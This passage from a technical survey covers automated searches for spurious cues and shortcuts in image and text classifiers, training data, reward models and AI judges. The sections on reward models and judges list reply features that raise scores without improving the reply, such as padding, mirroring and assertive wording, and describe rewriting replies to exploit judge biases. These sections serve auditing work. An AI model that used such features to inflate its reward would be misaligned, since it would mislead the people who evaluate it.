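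A network that has memorised its counterexamples makes this harder, because it treats them much like any other input. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, in *FACTS*, get round the problem by first training a cruder network that depends more heavily on the shortcut. The method works like this:

1. Train a network with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that restricts it to simple rules. If the spurious cue is easier to learn than the core feature, the network will mostly use the cue.
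2. Repeat this with several strengths of penalty. Keep the network whose probability for the correct label varies most within each class.
3. Sort the images of each class into 36 groups, using the crude network's scores and the representation from CLIP, so that each group gets similar scores and shows similar things.
4. Put the groups with the lowest accuracy first, and show a person the ten most typical images from each.

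The second step works because a network that relies on a cue scores images in the same class differently depending on whether they contain the cue. Suppose nine aeroplane photographs show the sky and a tenth shows a runway. A network that has memorised all ten might give each a 0.95 probability of being an aeroplane, with a variance of 0. A network that relies on the sky might give 0.9 to the nine with sky and 0.1 to the tenth, with a variance of about 0.06.

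The test used photographs of six kinds of object in six settings. Each kind of object appeared mostly in one setting, and each setting went with one kind of object 95% of the time, as grass did with birds. The other 30 combinations were the groups of counterexamples to find. On the training data, the gap in accuracy between the counterexamples and the other photographs was 0.1 percentage points for an ordinary network and 23 points for the crude network. The groups it found for birds included birds on water (21% accuracy), at sunset (22%) and in trees (33%), while accuracy for birds on grass was 100%. A person who saw these groups side by side could work out that the model relied on grass.

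On average, 62% of the ten images in the best-matching group were the right counterexamples, compared with 27% for Domino, an earlier program. On two simpler datasets, with only one or two groups to find, both programs scored 90% to 100%. These scores somewhat overstate how well both programs work, because choosing the best-matching group requires knowing the answer. The method also assumes that no image contains more than one spurious cue, which would not hold for the UrbanCars pictures. It cannot help if every horse image has a copyright tag and no other image does, because there are then no counterexamples to group.

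### What people conclude from the groups

A slice is a set of pictures, so somebody still has to describe what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people do this correctly. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs without planting any faults in it, and recruited 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and used each group to describe a kind of photograph on which the network did badly. The groups came from Domino, from a similar program called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the network's errors.

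The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
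| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its groups were still wrong.

The students had no good way to tell which descriptions to trust. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions based on the two programs. This is because the programs look for errors, and errors can share a feature that didn't cause them. Suppose a network misses 30% of giraffes, whether or not they are behind a fence. It would miss 30 out of 100 giraffes behind fences, and a program could put 20 of those photographs into one group. Every photograph in the group would show a fence, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that fences cause the errors.

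The three students who saw each group all described it the same way in only 25% of cases, such as when they all noticed broccoli on pizza. In 30% of cases, they gave three different descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should let people check a description immediately and show them photographs that contradict it. Even a correct description would only identify where the network fails, so an auditor looking for a shortcut would still have to work out which cue was responsible.

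### Cues written as yes/no tests

Another approach is to have a language model describe cues in words from the start. Ravuru and Srivastava do this with text, and they require each cue to come with a short piece of code that returns yes or no for any input. For example, the code might check whether two sentences share more than two words. Researchers can then use the code to count the cue across a whole dataset and to check whether an edit has removed it.

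For the sentence pairs in MNLI, the search went as follows:

1. GPT-4o read 5,000 examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed up to five cues per batch. This produced 625 candidates.
2. Programs removed duplicates, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each piece of code matched its description. GPT-4o rewrote the code that didn't. After another round of merging, 172 cues remained.
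3. A statistical test compared each cue with each label on 70% of the examples, with a limit on the false discovery rate. The odds of the label also had to be at least 1.5 times as high when the cue was present.
4. The cue had to pass again on the other 30%. The program then dropped cues that were nearly universal for a label or that predicted it poorly, grouped those that tended to occur together, and kept the ten with the highest scores.
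5. For each of the ten, the program looked at examples where the cue was present but its usual label was wrong. It checked whether the classifier gave that label more often there than when the cue was absent.
6. GPT-4o edited the cue out of examples to test whether the classifier relied on it.

The number ten is a setting, so it doesn't indicate how many shortcuts the data contain. One full run cost about $10 in language model fees, far less than paying people to read for weeks.

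### Editing a cue out of a text

Researchers call an edited input of this kind a counterfactual. For each pair of original and edited text, the effect is

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where p is the classifier's probability for the label that goes with the cue. If removing the cue lowers this probability while the correct label stays the same, the classifier was using something that the edit removed. Ravuru and Srivastava required an average drop of more than three percentage points, with a p-value below 0.01.

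The code for detecting the cue confirmed that it was gone. Qwen3-32B then labelled the edited text without seeing the intended label, and GPT-4o redid the edit if the labels differed. A person checked 100 accepted edits from two datasets and found that 94 had kept their label and 98 had properly removed the cue.

The table shows the results for MNLI, with the average drop for BERT in percentage points.

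| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Drop | Reliance detected in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many shared words (three versions) | Entailment | 3.1–3.5 | 11.4–15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | Both |
| A negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 8.6 | Both |
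| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.4 | 6.7 | BERT |
| An absolute word in each sentence, only one of them negative | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

A search of the data alone would have given the same ten cues for both models, although BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

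Surprisingly, the cue in the last row has the highest odds ratio but failed the test for both models. A strong correlation in the data need not affect a model, as Ravuru and Srivastava conclude, but this cue is a poor example because the result for BERT probably reflects the small sample. The researchers had only 27 usable pairs for the cue, and by their own calculation the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. BERT's average drop was also larger than for two of the cues that passed, and nearly every example that contains this cue also contains the one in the row above, on which BERT did rely.

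An edit can also remove less than it seems to. In one published example, the second sentence says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal can take a certain form because no one knows the style. The edited version says that the temples "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". The code counts the negation as removed because "cannot" isn't on its list of negation words, but the sentence is as negative as before. This method measures only the effect of the listed words, so a model that relied on negation more generally could appear not to rely on it.

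Other edits remove too much. When a text contained several of the cues, GPT-4o tried to remove them all at once, so part of the drop measured for one cue may come from removing the others. The researchers therefore treat each drop as an upper limit on that cue's effect.

### Identity groups and sentiment words

The same search did well on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Human annotators had also recorded which of eight identity groups each comment mentioned, but the search didn't use this information. Six of the ten cues it selected contained words for these groups, and together they covered every group except "male" and "female". A simpler method, which listed the ten single words most associated with a label, found only insults.

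These cues also helped correct the model. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups balanced by the cues raised accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% on the identity group where the model did worst. An earlier team had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand. However, the simple word list did better than the ten cues with a different correction method, so the cues' advantage depends on the method used.

Removing words like "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect on CivilComments, lowering BERT's probability for "toxic" by 67 points. Many people would call such insults a core feature of a toxic comment. The only safeguard against core features is an instruction telling GPT-4o to propose cues that aren't essential to the task. The later steps test whether a cue predicts the label and whether the model relies on it, and a core feature can pass both tests.

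For sentiment, the search selected ten cues for each of two collections of film reviews, nearly all of them lists of words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Five had enough examples to test in one collection and eight in the other. BERT relied on none of them, with average changes of only 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct outcome, because sentiment words are what the task is about. But the edited reviews had to stay just as positive or negative, so other words would still have revealed the sentiment. The result shows only that BERT didn't depend on those particular words in one training run. The reviews could still contain shortcuts, since the search produced few cues besides sentiment words.

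A more basic limit is that the search misses any cue that can't be written as a test. Code can easily count words, bullet points or shared vocabulary, but it can't easily recognise a sarcastic tone, a topic or a writer's style. The researchers list topic and style among the cues their search can't detect.

### Correlations between latents in a collection of texts

Sparse autoencoder latents can respond to some of these properties. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used these latents to search texts for any two properties that unexpectedly occur together. The texts can come from any source, because the model that supplies the latents only has to process them. They used Llama 3.3 70B with a dictionary of 65,536 latents, and a language model wrote short descriptions for 61,521 of them.

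For each text, the program records which latents were active anywhere in it. It then scores every pair of latents, i and j, by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / −ln P(i, j)

P(i) is the share of texts in which latent i is active, and P(i, j) is the share in which latents i and j are both active. The score is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose two latents are each active in 20 of 1,000 texts and overlap in 10. If they were independent, they would overlap in 0.4 texts on average, so the score is ln 25 / ln 100, or 0.70.

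Most high-scoring pairs are uninteresting, such as "dog" and "pet", so the program keeps only pairs whose descriptions have little in common. With about 1.9 billion possible pairs, the search relies heavily on this filter, which can fail if the descriptions are wrong.

To test the method, the team mixed 990 ordinary texts with ten artificial ones that paired Croatian with emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative economic opinions with an academic tone. The latents recovered all of these planted correlations. For comparison, the team gave a language model the same 1,000 texts in ten different orders, each time asking for up to ten correlations between clearly different features. The model found the planted correlations in some orders but not in others. The experiments mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team chose for its low cost, and stronger models have appeared since. Even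 so, an auditor who asks a language model directly should shuffle the texts and ask again.

On 5,000 comments from CivilComments, latents for offensive language occurred together with latents for race, gender and religion. This agrees with the yes/no tests, although the two methods have little in common.

The team's most convincing example comes from the data used to train Tulu-3, a language model built on Llama 3.1 8B. In 10,000 training examples, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt tended to occur with a latent for "hope" in the reply. This was because answers to mathematical problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which the model that generated the data had instructions to write. Jiang and colleagues then gave Tulu-3 new prompts. It produced the phrase when a problem had several parts and featured a character, even in some programming problems.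 Another model built on Llama 3.1 8B never produced it. Nobody had labelled anything or suspected a cue beforehand, and the new prompts confirmed that the correlation had affected the model.

The dictionary is learned from general conversations, so a correlation specific to one dataset is less likely to have merged two features into a single latent. Feature splitting and absorption can still hide a feature, and a person still has to read the texts behind the top pairs and decide which pairs are worth testing.

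### Cues in preference data

Reward models and AI judges are natural targets for such searches, because people find it hard to say exactly why one reply is better than another. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first four steps of their search on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models that marks replies as chosen or rejected. Some of the cues they found are:

| Part of the benchmark | Cue in the reply | Goes with | Odds ratio |
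|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | An apology | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | An offer to help solve the problem "step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

The researchers describe these as known biases of reward models, but they didn't run a reward model, so the table only shows correlations in the benchmark. Some of these may be legitimate, since a reply that apologises and refuses to give out personal information is often the right one. The length cues are more worrying for anyone who uses the benchmark, because a reward model that just gave long replies lower scores would do well on the "Focus" questions.

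The search also found that replies naming one of the Hogwarts houses were more likely to be chosen. This correlation probably comes from a single question. If replies to that question ended up in both parts of the data, the second test could not have shown that the correlation was a coincidence.

*One Bias After Another* tested five strong reward models and found that biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier attempts to remove them. It also found biases related to the writing styles of particular language models and the order in which answers appear.

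### Searching for the biases of AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that developers ask to choose the better of two replies. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, built a program that looks for new biases in such judges, starting from a list of seven known ones. It repeats these steps up to four times:

1. A larger language model, the teacher, rewrites the worse reply in each pair to appeal to a bias on the list, without making the reply correct.
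2. The judge chooses a reply and explains its choice. When it chooses wrongly, the program asks it to explain its reasoning further.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases that they suggest and merges duplicates.
4. For each new bias, the teacher rewrites the worse replies in a separate test set. If the judge's error rate goes up, the bias joins the list.

The program found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges, including a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information and a preference for answers that repeat the source word for word. Rewriting replies to appeal to the new biases raised the judges' error rates by 4.5 to 10.8 percentage points on average.

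These counts are probably too high, because any increase in errors counts as confirmation. A rewrite with no systematic effect would still change some of the judge's choices, and would increase errors about half the time. The average increases are too large to be due to chance alone, but chance could explain many individual entries on the list.

Rewriting also made the replies longer, and judges are known to favour longer replies. Lai and colleagues checked this by cutting the rewritten replies to about the length of the originals.

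| Judge | Errors, original replies | Errors, rewritten | Errors, rewritten and cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.7% | 54.7% | 36.1% |

More than 85% of the increase disappeared, but they conclude from the remainder that length isn't the main cause. Cutting a reply can also remove the passage that appealed to the bias, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of that passage. A better test would keep the reply the same length when first rewriting it.

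The team came closer to this in a new benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, where the rewritten replies are only 8.4% longer than the originals. They used ten biases found in the smallest judge and kept 1,178 pairs that a stronger model had misjudged. GPT-4o chose the wrong reply in 74.7% of them, and the best of the five models tested did so in 20.4%. Because the team selected pairs that a model had already misjudged, these figures overstate how often judges would fail on ordinary replies, but they show that biases found in a small model can affect much larger ones.

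### Explaining a reward model's scores

A reward model gives each reply a score without an explanation. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to compare a higher-scoring reply with a lower-scoring one and describe a behaviour that might explain the difference. They tested each description with two edits. If the description is correct, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring reply should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring reply should lower that reply's score.

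If a language model tends to improve any text it edits, adding almost any behaviour will seem to raise the score. The second edit guards against this because it has to lower the score, which the same tendency would make harder. The team trained the explainer to prefer descriptions that had passed both tests.

After this training, 38% to 48% of the descriptions passed both edits, depending on the models, compared with 35% to 38% of the descriptions from GPT-4o. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about 25% would pass. The training helped, but more than half of the descriptions still failed, so an auditor should run the edits before accepting one.

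The team then applied the explainer to 50 pairs of replies scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. After filtering the descriptions with edits and combining similar ones, they reported six mechanisms that could raise a score without improving the reply. They illustrated each with a question whose right answer is that a model's accuracy will be around 70%.

| Mechanism | What changes in the reply |
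|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | It says the same thing again in other words |
| Polished prestige style | "Expect" becomes "anticipate" |
| Contextual mirroring | It first repeats details from the question |
| Scope broadening | It mentions related measures that nobody asked about |
| Assertive decisiveness | "Can expect" becomes "should expect" |
| Quantified uncertainty | It adds a confidence of 80–90% |

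These descriptions are more specific than "length" or "confidence", which makes them easier to test. Some of them overlap, since repeating the question makes a reply longer. Fifty pairs from one reward model are too few to show how common each mechanism is.

He and colleagues also added such mechanisms to rejected replies and trained the reward model on the results. Its accuracy on a benchmark of misleading replies rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so only about 2.5 points of the improvement came from targeting the mechanisms.

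### When a search finds nothing

None of the 95 candidate cues passed the statistical tests on the part of RewardBench2 that checks whether replies follow precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that these replies may contain no superficial cues, or may contain some that the yes/no tests can't express.

A search can also fail later, when it tests candidate cues. The cue with 27 usable pairs had about a 34% chance of showing an effect. If a model relied on three such cues and the tests were independent, the chance of missing all three and giving the auditor an empty list would be 0.66³, or 29%.

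An automated search can also miss correlations that are never among its candidates. About 4,000 latents in the dictionary used by Jiang and colleagues had no description, possibly because the company that provided it had removed many latents for harmful content. A search that relies on descriptions could not report correlations involving these latents. In the search for judges' biases, Lai and colleagues' program found 12 biases in Mistral-7B after one round with a quarter of a dataset, and 27 with all of it. So although the list of biases grew more slowly with each round, that does not necessarily mean it was nearly complete.

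An auditor can plant cues to estimate what a search would miss, as in the test with ten artificial texts among 990. If the search recovers a planted cue at a given frequency, an empty result is some evidence against similar cues that are at least as common. It is little evidence against rarer cues, or against kinds of cues that the auditor didn't think to plant.

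## Automated search inside the model

A search of the data produces a list of cues, and someone then has to check which of them the model uses. Other programs start from the trained model. They use its weights to find the features that add most to the score for each class, and a person then labels those features.

### Shortlists for people to label

The last layer of an image classifier usually computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations before it. ResNet-50, a common design, has 2,048 of these activations, and ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes. A reviewer would have to examine about two million pairs to check every activation for every class.

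Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, cut this number by replacing the last layer with a sparse one, in which most weights are zero. The rest of the network stayed the same. For a simple numerical label, their method picks the weights β that minimise

(1/2N) ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ [ (1 − α)/2 × ‖β‖² + α × ‖β‖₁ ]

The first part is the error on N examples with activations X and labels y. The second part is a penalty on the weights that includes ‖β‖₁, the sum of their absolute values, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. A higher λ removes more features.

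On ImageNet, the sparse layer needed only about 20 to 30 activations per class to reach 72.2% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the original layer. Its highest-weighted features also accounted for more of its accuracy. With only the top ten features kept for each class, the sparse layer was 69.8% accurate and the original layer 58.5%. For a BERT model that classified sentence sentiment, the top five features gave 90.4% accuracy with the sparse layer and 53.1% with the original, which is little better than guessing. An auditor who reads only the top features of an ordinary last layer can therefore miss most of what the layer uses.

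People also understood the sparse layers better. Wong and colleagues showed them five features that a layer used to identify an unnamed class, then asked which of three photographs the model gave the highest probability of belonging to that class. They chose correctly 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the original layer, compared with 33% for guessing.

Other researchers had retrained a BERT model to stop treating the names of religions and other groups as signs of a toxic comment. The sparse layer showed that the model now treated these names as signs that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to three toxic comments made the model classify them as non-toxic, but their scores fell by only 0.03 to 0.06, and all three had been just above the cutoff of 0.5. A sparse layer also creates a slightly different model, which may use a feature that the original hardly used or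 ignore one that the original used.

Inspecting even 20 features for each of 1,000 classes would take 333 hours at one minute per feature. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) looked at five per class in *Spuriosity Rankings*, choosing them by multiplying each feature's average activation in the class by its weight. They extended *Salient ImageNet* from 232 classes to all 1,000. Five paid workers judged whether each feature belonged to the main object, using the five photographs that activated it most, heatmaps, and copies altered to strengthen the feature. The 768 new classes required 19,200 of these judgements, or about 240 hours of work and $1,920 in wages at the reported rates of pay. The workers classed 630 of the 5,000 features as spurious, in 357 classes.

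Wang and colleagues then used the spurious features to rank the photographs in each class. A photograph's spuriosity is its average activation on those features, measured in standard deviations from the class average. Otters in water rank highest and otters on land rank lowest, so an auditor can find counterexamples without collecting new data. All 89 models tested were less accurate on the lowest-ranked photographs. The models also tended to have their largest accuracy gaps in the same classes, which suggests that most of the problem comes from the training data.

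### Hummingbirds and bird feeders

A feature can add a lot to the scores of a few photographs and still have a low average contribution. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the "hummingbird" score of every hummingbird photograph, while another adds 5 to the scores of only the 15% that show a bird feeder. The second feature's average contribution is only 0.75, so a search that ranks features by their average would put it well below the first. But its contribution varies more between photographs, with a variance of 3.2 compared with 0.

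Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore searched for variation. Their method works on one class at a time:

1. Multiply each activation by its weight for the class, which gives its contribution to the score.
2. Find the directions along which these contributions vary most between the photographs of the class. Each direction, or component, can combine many activations.
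3. For each of the top 128 components, start from a grey image and change it to make the component as strong as possible.
4. Keep the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigns to the class.
5. Show a person each of these images, the five training photographs with the highest values for that component, and heatmaps for all six.

The person marked a component as spurious if the image mainly showed something other than the class, the five photographs all contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly missed the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person checked the 337 marked components and removed 15, leaving 322 spurious features in 230 classes. These included bird feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas.

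To test the results, the team collected real photographs that showed a spurious feature without the class. Four networks classified photographs of feeders as hummingbirds, even when there were bees on the feeders and although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The dataset has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. The team kept only photographs that at least two of the four networks had got wrong, so the dataset doesn't measure how often such errors happen in practice.

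The earlier search had reported no spurious feature for 46 of these 100 classes, including hummingbirds. When Neuhaus and colleagues ran their method on the network from that search, the feeder appeared among the top five components, whereas the top five single activations all responded to similar photographs of the birds.

That comparison favours the newer method, because its results determined which 100 classes went into the dataset. The earlier search had found spurious features in 357 classes, so in at least 127 classes it found one and Neuhaus and colleagues did not. Part of the difference comes from their stricter definition, which required the feature alone to trigger the class. Still, two careful searches of the same collection produced very different lists, and an auditor with only one list would have had little reason to suspect it was incomplete.

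### Finding concepts in the weights

Labelling pictures takes time, and a person may describe what they share incorrectly. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, introduced BEE, a program that finds possible shortcuts and names them. It uses a model such as CLIP, which turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that a photograph of a forest and the word "forest" end up close together. A class's weights in the last layer have the same length as an embedding, which means that a program can compare them with words directly. BEE works like this:

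1. A program writes captions for the training pictures, and another extracts key phrases from them. These are the candidate concepts.
2. BEE sets each class's weights to the embedding of the class's name, then trains the last layer on the labelled pictures. Training pulls the weights towards anything that helps to predict the label.
3. A language model and a dictionary remove the concepts that belong to any of the classes.
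4. BEE scores each remaining concept by how much closer it is to one class's weights than to another's, and keeps those that come before the scores level off.

In a toy version with two dimensions, "fire truck" has the embedding (1, 0) and "firefighter" has (0, 1). The weights for fire trucks start at (1, 0), so their similarity to "firefighter" is 0. If most fire trucks in the training pictures appear next to firefighters, training might move the weights to (0.8, 0.6), which would raise their similarity to "firefighter" to 0.6.

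There are two published versions of the score. The paper subtracts the concept's lowest similarity to any class. bit-ml's *BEE Aware of Spuriousness*, a post by the same team, subtracts its highest similarity to any other class. The choice can change which concept comes first, as in this invented example for the class "fire truck":

| Concept | Similarity to fire truck | Ambulance | Peafowl | Minus the lowest | Minus the highest other |
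|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Brick garage | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The post's version looks for concepts unique to one class, so it would give a low score to a cue that two classes share. The paper's version would report firefighters for both fire trucks and ambulances. The paper's formula and pseudocode both use the lowest similarity, so its results were presumably computed that way too.

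To check the concepts that BEE found for ImageNet, the team generated 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the same animal with the concept. They made sure that the class linked to the concept did not appear.

| Animal | Added concept | Correct before | Correct after | Class linked to the concept | Share given that class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firefighters | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck | 93.4% |
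| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword | 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster | 37.2% |

The firefighter result is convincing because nearly all the errors were the one BEE had predicted. With the Bernese mountain dog, the network put about half of the pictures in some third class, so much of the drop could come from the picture being more crowded. The team had also picked these three cases as examples. When they repeated the firefighter test with 40 pictures from a different generator, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, a much smaller drop than with the first generator. Other networks trained on ImageNet made the same kind of mistake to very different degrees. With firefighters in the picture, AlexNet, an early design, recognised 4.6% of the peafowl, while Swin-B, a more recent network, recognised 81.5%.

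BEE also examined a classifier that reads doctors' notes on chest X-rays and decides whether they report an abnormality. It found that the classifier linked the phrases "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" to the label "no finding". In the training data, notes on healthy patients often state that the examination showed no problems, while other notes describe the disease directly. The classifier labelled an invented sentence "no finding" even though the sentence described disease in both the examination and the radiograph. The effect was small on real notes, where adding "chest examination" to every note lowered the share of abnormal cases that the classifier caught by about two percentage points.

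BEE's main advantage is that it doesn't need counterexamples. The team removed every counterexample from the waterbird photographs and trained a last layer on the rest, penalizing it when one class's weights were closer to a suspicious concept than the other class's weights were. Accuracy on the worst group was 57.9%, compared with 43.2% for standard training and 46.6% when the penalty used random concepts that had passed the filter. In photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was correlated with gender, the penalty hardly helped (10.4% compared with 9.6%).

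This doesn't contradict the proof that data alone cannot determine which correlation is spurious, because the language model and the dictionary supply information about which concepts belong to a class. That information can be wrong. For offensive comments, the final list of spurious concepts included "troll" and "hate", which many people would consider good evidence that a comment is offensive. BEE also can't report anything the captions leave out, such as a small copyright tag or the faint pattern of a scanner.

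### Concept circuits

Other searches look at several layers, because a shortcut may develop well before the last one. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) studied vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and process them together. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses latents from one layer to predict what the network will compute in that layer and later ones, rather than reconstructing a single layer's activations. Its weights therefore give a connection strength between any early latent and any later one, and this strength is the same for every picture. They call the resulting network of latents a concept circuit.

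To look for shortcuts, the program picks the latent that adds most to the score for a class. It then compares two numbers for every earlier latent: the strength of its connection to that latent, and how often the two are active in the same picture of the class. The result depends on the combination:

| Connection | Often active together | Rarely active together |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Core feature | Shortcut |
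| Weak | Common, but not used | – |

The program flagged a graffiti latent for freight cars and a bird feeder latent for hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues had found the same two shortcuts. Nobody had to label features as core or spurious, but people still had to look at pictures to work out what each latent meant.

The method needs pictures in which the cue appears with the class about as often as it does in reality. Chen and colleagues pooled photographs from ImageNet and two other collections to reduce the bias of any single source. If all three collections showed most hummingbirds at feeders, the feeder feature would be active in most pictures and would count as core. The same rule could also flag a core feature as spurious if the feature is only occasionally visible, like the inside of a bird's beak.

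A more serious problem is that the search for shortcuts looks for strong connections between latents that are rarely active together. Two latents can appear strongly connected because their directions happen to overlap, even though the network doesn't use the connection. The team found that this was common among latents that are rarely active together, so they normally multiply each connection by the share of pictures in which both latents are active. This correction helped. In a model trained on ImageNet, replacing the ten most strongly connected latents with their average values lowered accuracy from 70% to 44% when the connections were corrected, but only to 60% when they weren't. Since the search looks for the kind of pair that the correction discounts, some of the latents it flags may do nothing. Two of its examples match earlier findings, but they don't show how many of the other flagged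 latents affect the network.

### Concept ranking for medical models

Concept activation has the drawback that the user must think of the concept and collect pictures of it. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, avoid this by testing tens of thousands of concepts at once. Large multimodal models are language models that also accept pictures, and the team wanted to know what they look at when someone asks whether a skin lesion is malignant. The method takes a list of concepts, such as the 20,000 most common English words plus some medical terms, and goes through these steps:

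1. A model like CLIP scores how well each word matches each picture.
2. For each word, a linear regression finds the direction in the multimodal model's activations that best predicts these scores.
3. As in TCAV, the gradient gives the model's sensitivity to that direction, here for the answer "malignant".
4. The program repeats all this on random resamples of the pictures and reports the words whose average effect differs significantly from zero, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of words.

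The team first tried the method on artificial pictures of simple shapes, where they could control what the model learned. In one test, they trained models to treat a feature such as colour as evidence against the label, then gave the program pictures in which that feature was positively correlated with the label. The program got the direction of the effect right in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a method that only looked at correlations between the pictures and the model's answers. This is good evidence that the gradient reflects how the model uses a feature, even when the auditor's pictures contain a misleading correlation.

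The method's scores for position ("left", "right", "top" and "bottom") did not match the effect of moving the shapes, although its scores for the other six pairs of features worked reasonably well. Heatmaps show position better, so the two tools complement each other. The significance test is also weaker than it looks, because resampling the same pictures more often makes the average effect look more certain without adding information. With enough repeats, almost any word would pass. Janizek and colleagues rightly treat the list as hypotheses and test them by editing pictures.

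### From active to relied on

Many searches of language models still rank latents only by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour, on the assumption that changing those latents will change the behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested this assumption on four language models.

One example is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which the model Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked one latent first for this kind of question, but switching it off barely affected the probability. Switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less. The team picked the example after seeing the overall results, so it is only an illustration.

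The reason is the same as for horse photos that always have a copyright tag. Suppose two activations are equal in every text, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not change the output. Guo and colleagues prove that when an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary in the data, the statistics generally cannot determine the size or even the sign of its effect.

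With access to the model, an auditor can estimate the effect from the gradient:

estimated effect = average of (change made to the activations × gradient of the output)

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model for each text, which is far less computation than switching off thousands of latents in turn. For small changes, the gradient's estimate of the effect was almost exactly right, and it was typically only 3% to 5% as large as a line fitted to the statistics implied. When the team switched off single latents, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the fitted line. This comparison makes the line look worse than it is. The line used only the last position in the text, so it predicted no effect for latents active only at earlier positions, and the team counted those predictions as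 wrong.

Choosing a latent to act on was harder. In 28 comparisons, the team amplified each candidate latent and recorded which had the largest effect on the output. The gradient had ranked that latent first in 16 comparisons, the statistical method in three, and the fitted line in one. With changes five times as large, the gradient estimate was usually far off. The gradient is therefore a good way to narrow a statistical shortlist, but an auditor still has to test the remaining latents with real interventions of the size that matters. The tasks were also simple ones, such as naming capitals and doing sums, and none involved a shortcut, so results for shortcuts could differ.

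### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have known faults, such as merged features, and these results add to an argument about whether they are worth using. In one large evaluation, researchers trained classifiers to detect 113 known properties of texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using an autoencoder's latents did no better than those using the model's activations directly, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. In another evaluation, asking a language model to mention something worked better than amplifying the matching latent. After such results, a Google DeepMind team said it would give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

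Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that these were the wrong tests, because in each one the researcher already knew the concept and only had to detect it or act on it. Many good methods can do that, and an autoencoder is at a disadvantage because its reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations. The authors argue that autoencoders are much more useful when nobody knows the concept yet, because they produce a long list of candidates without the researcher having to specify what to look for. Their examples include finding what makes people click on a headline, and they recommend the same approach for finding spurious correlations.

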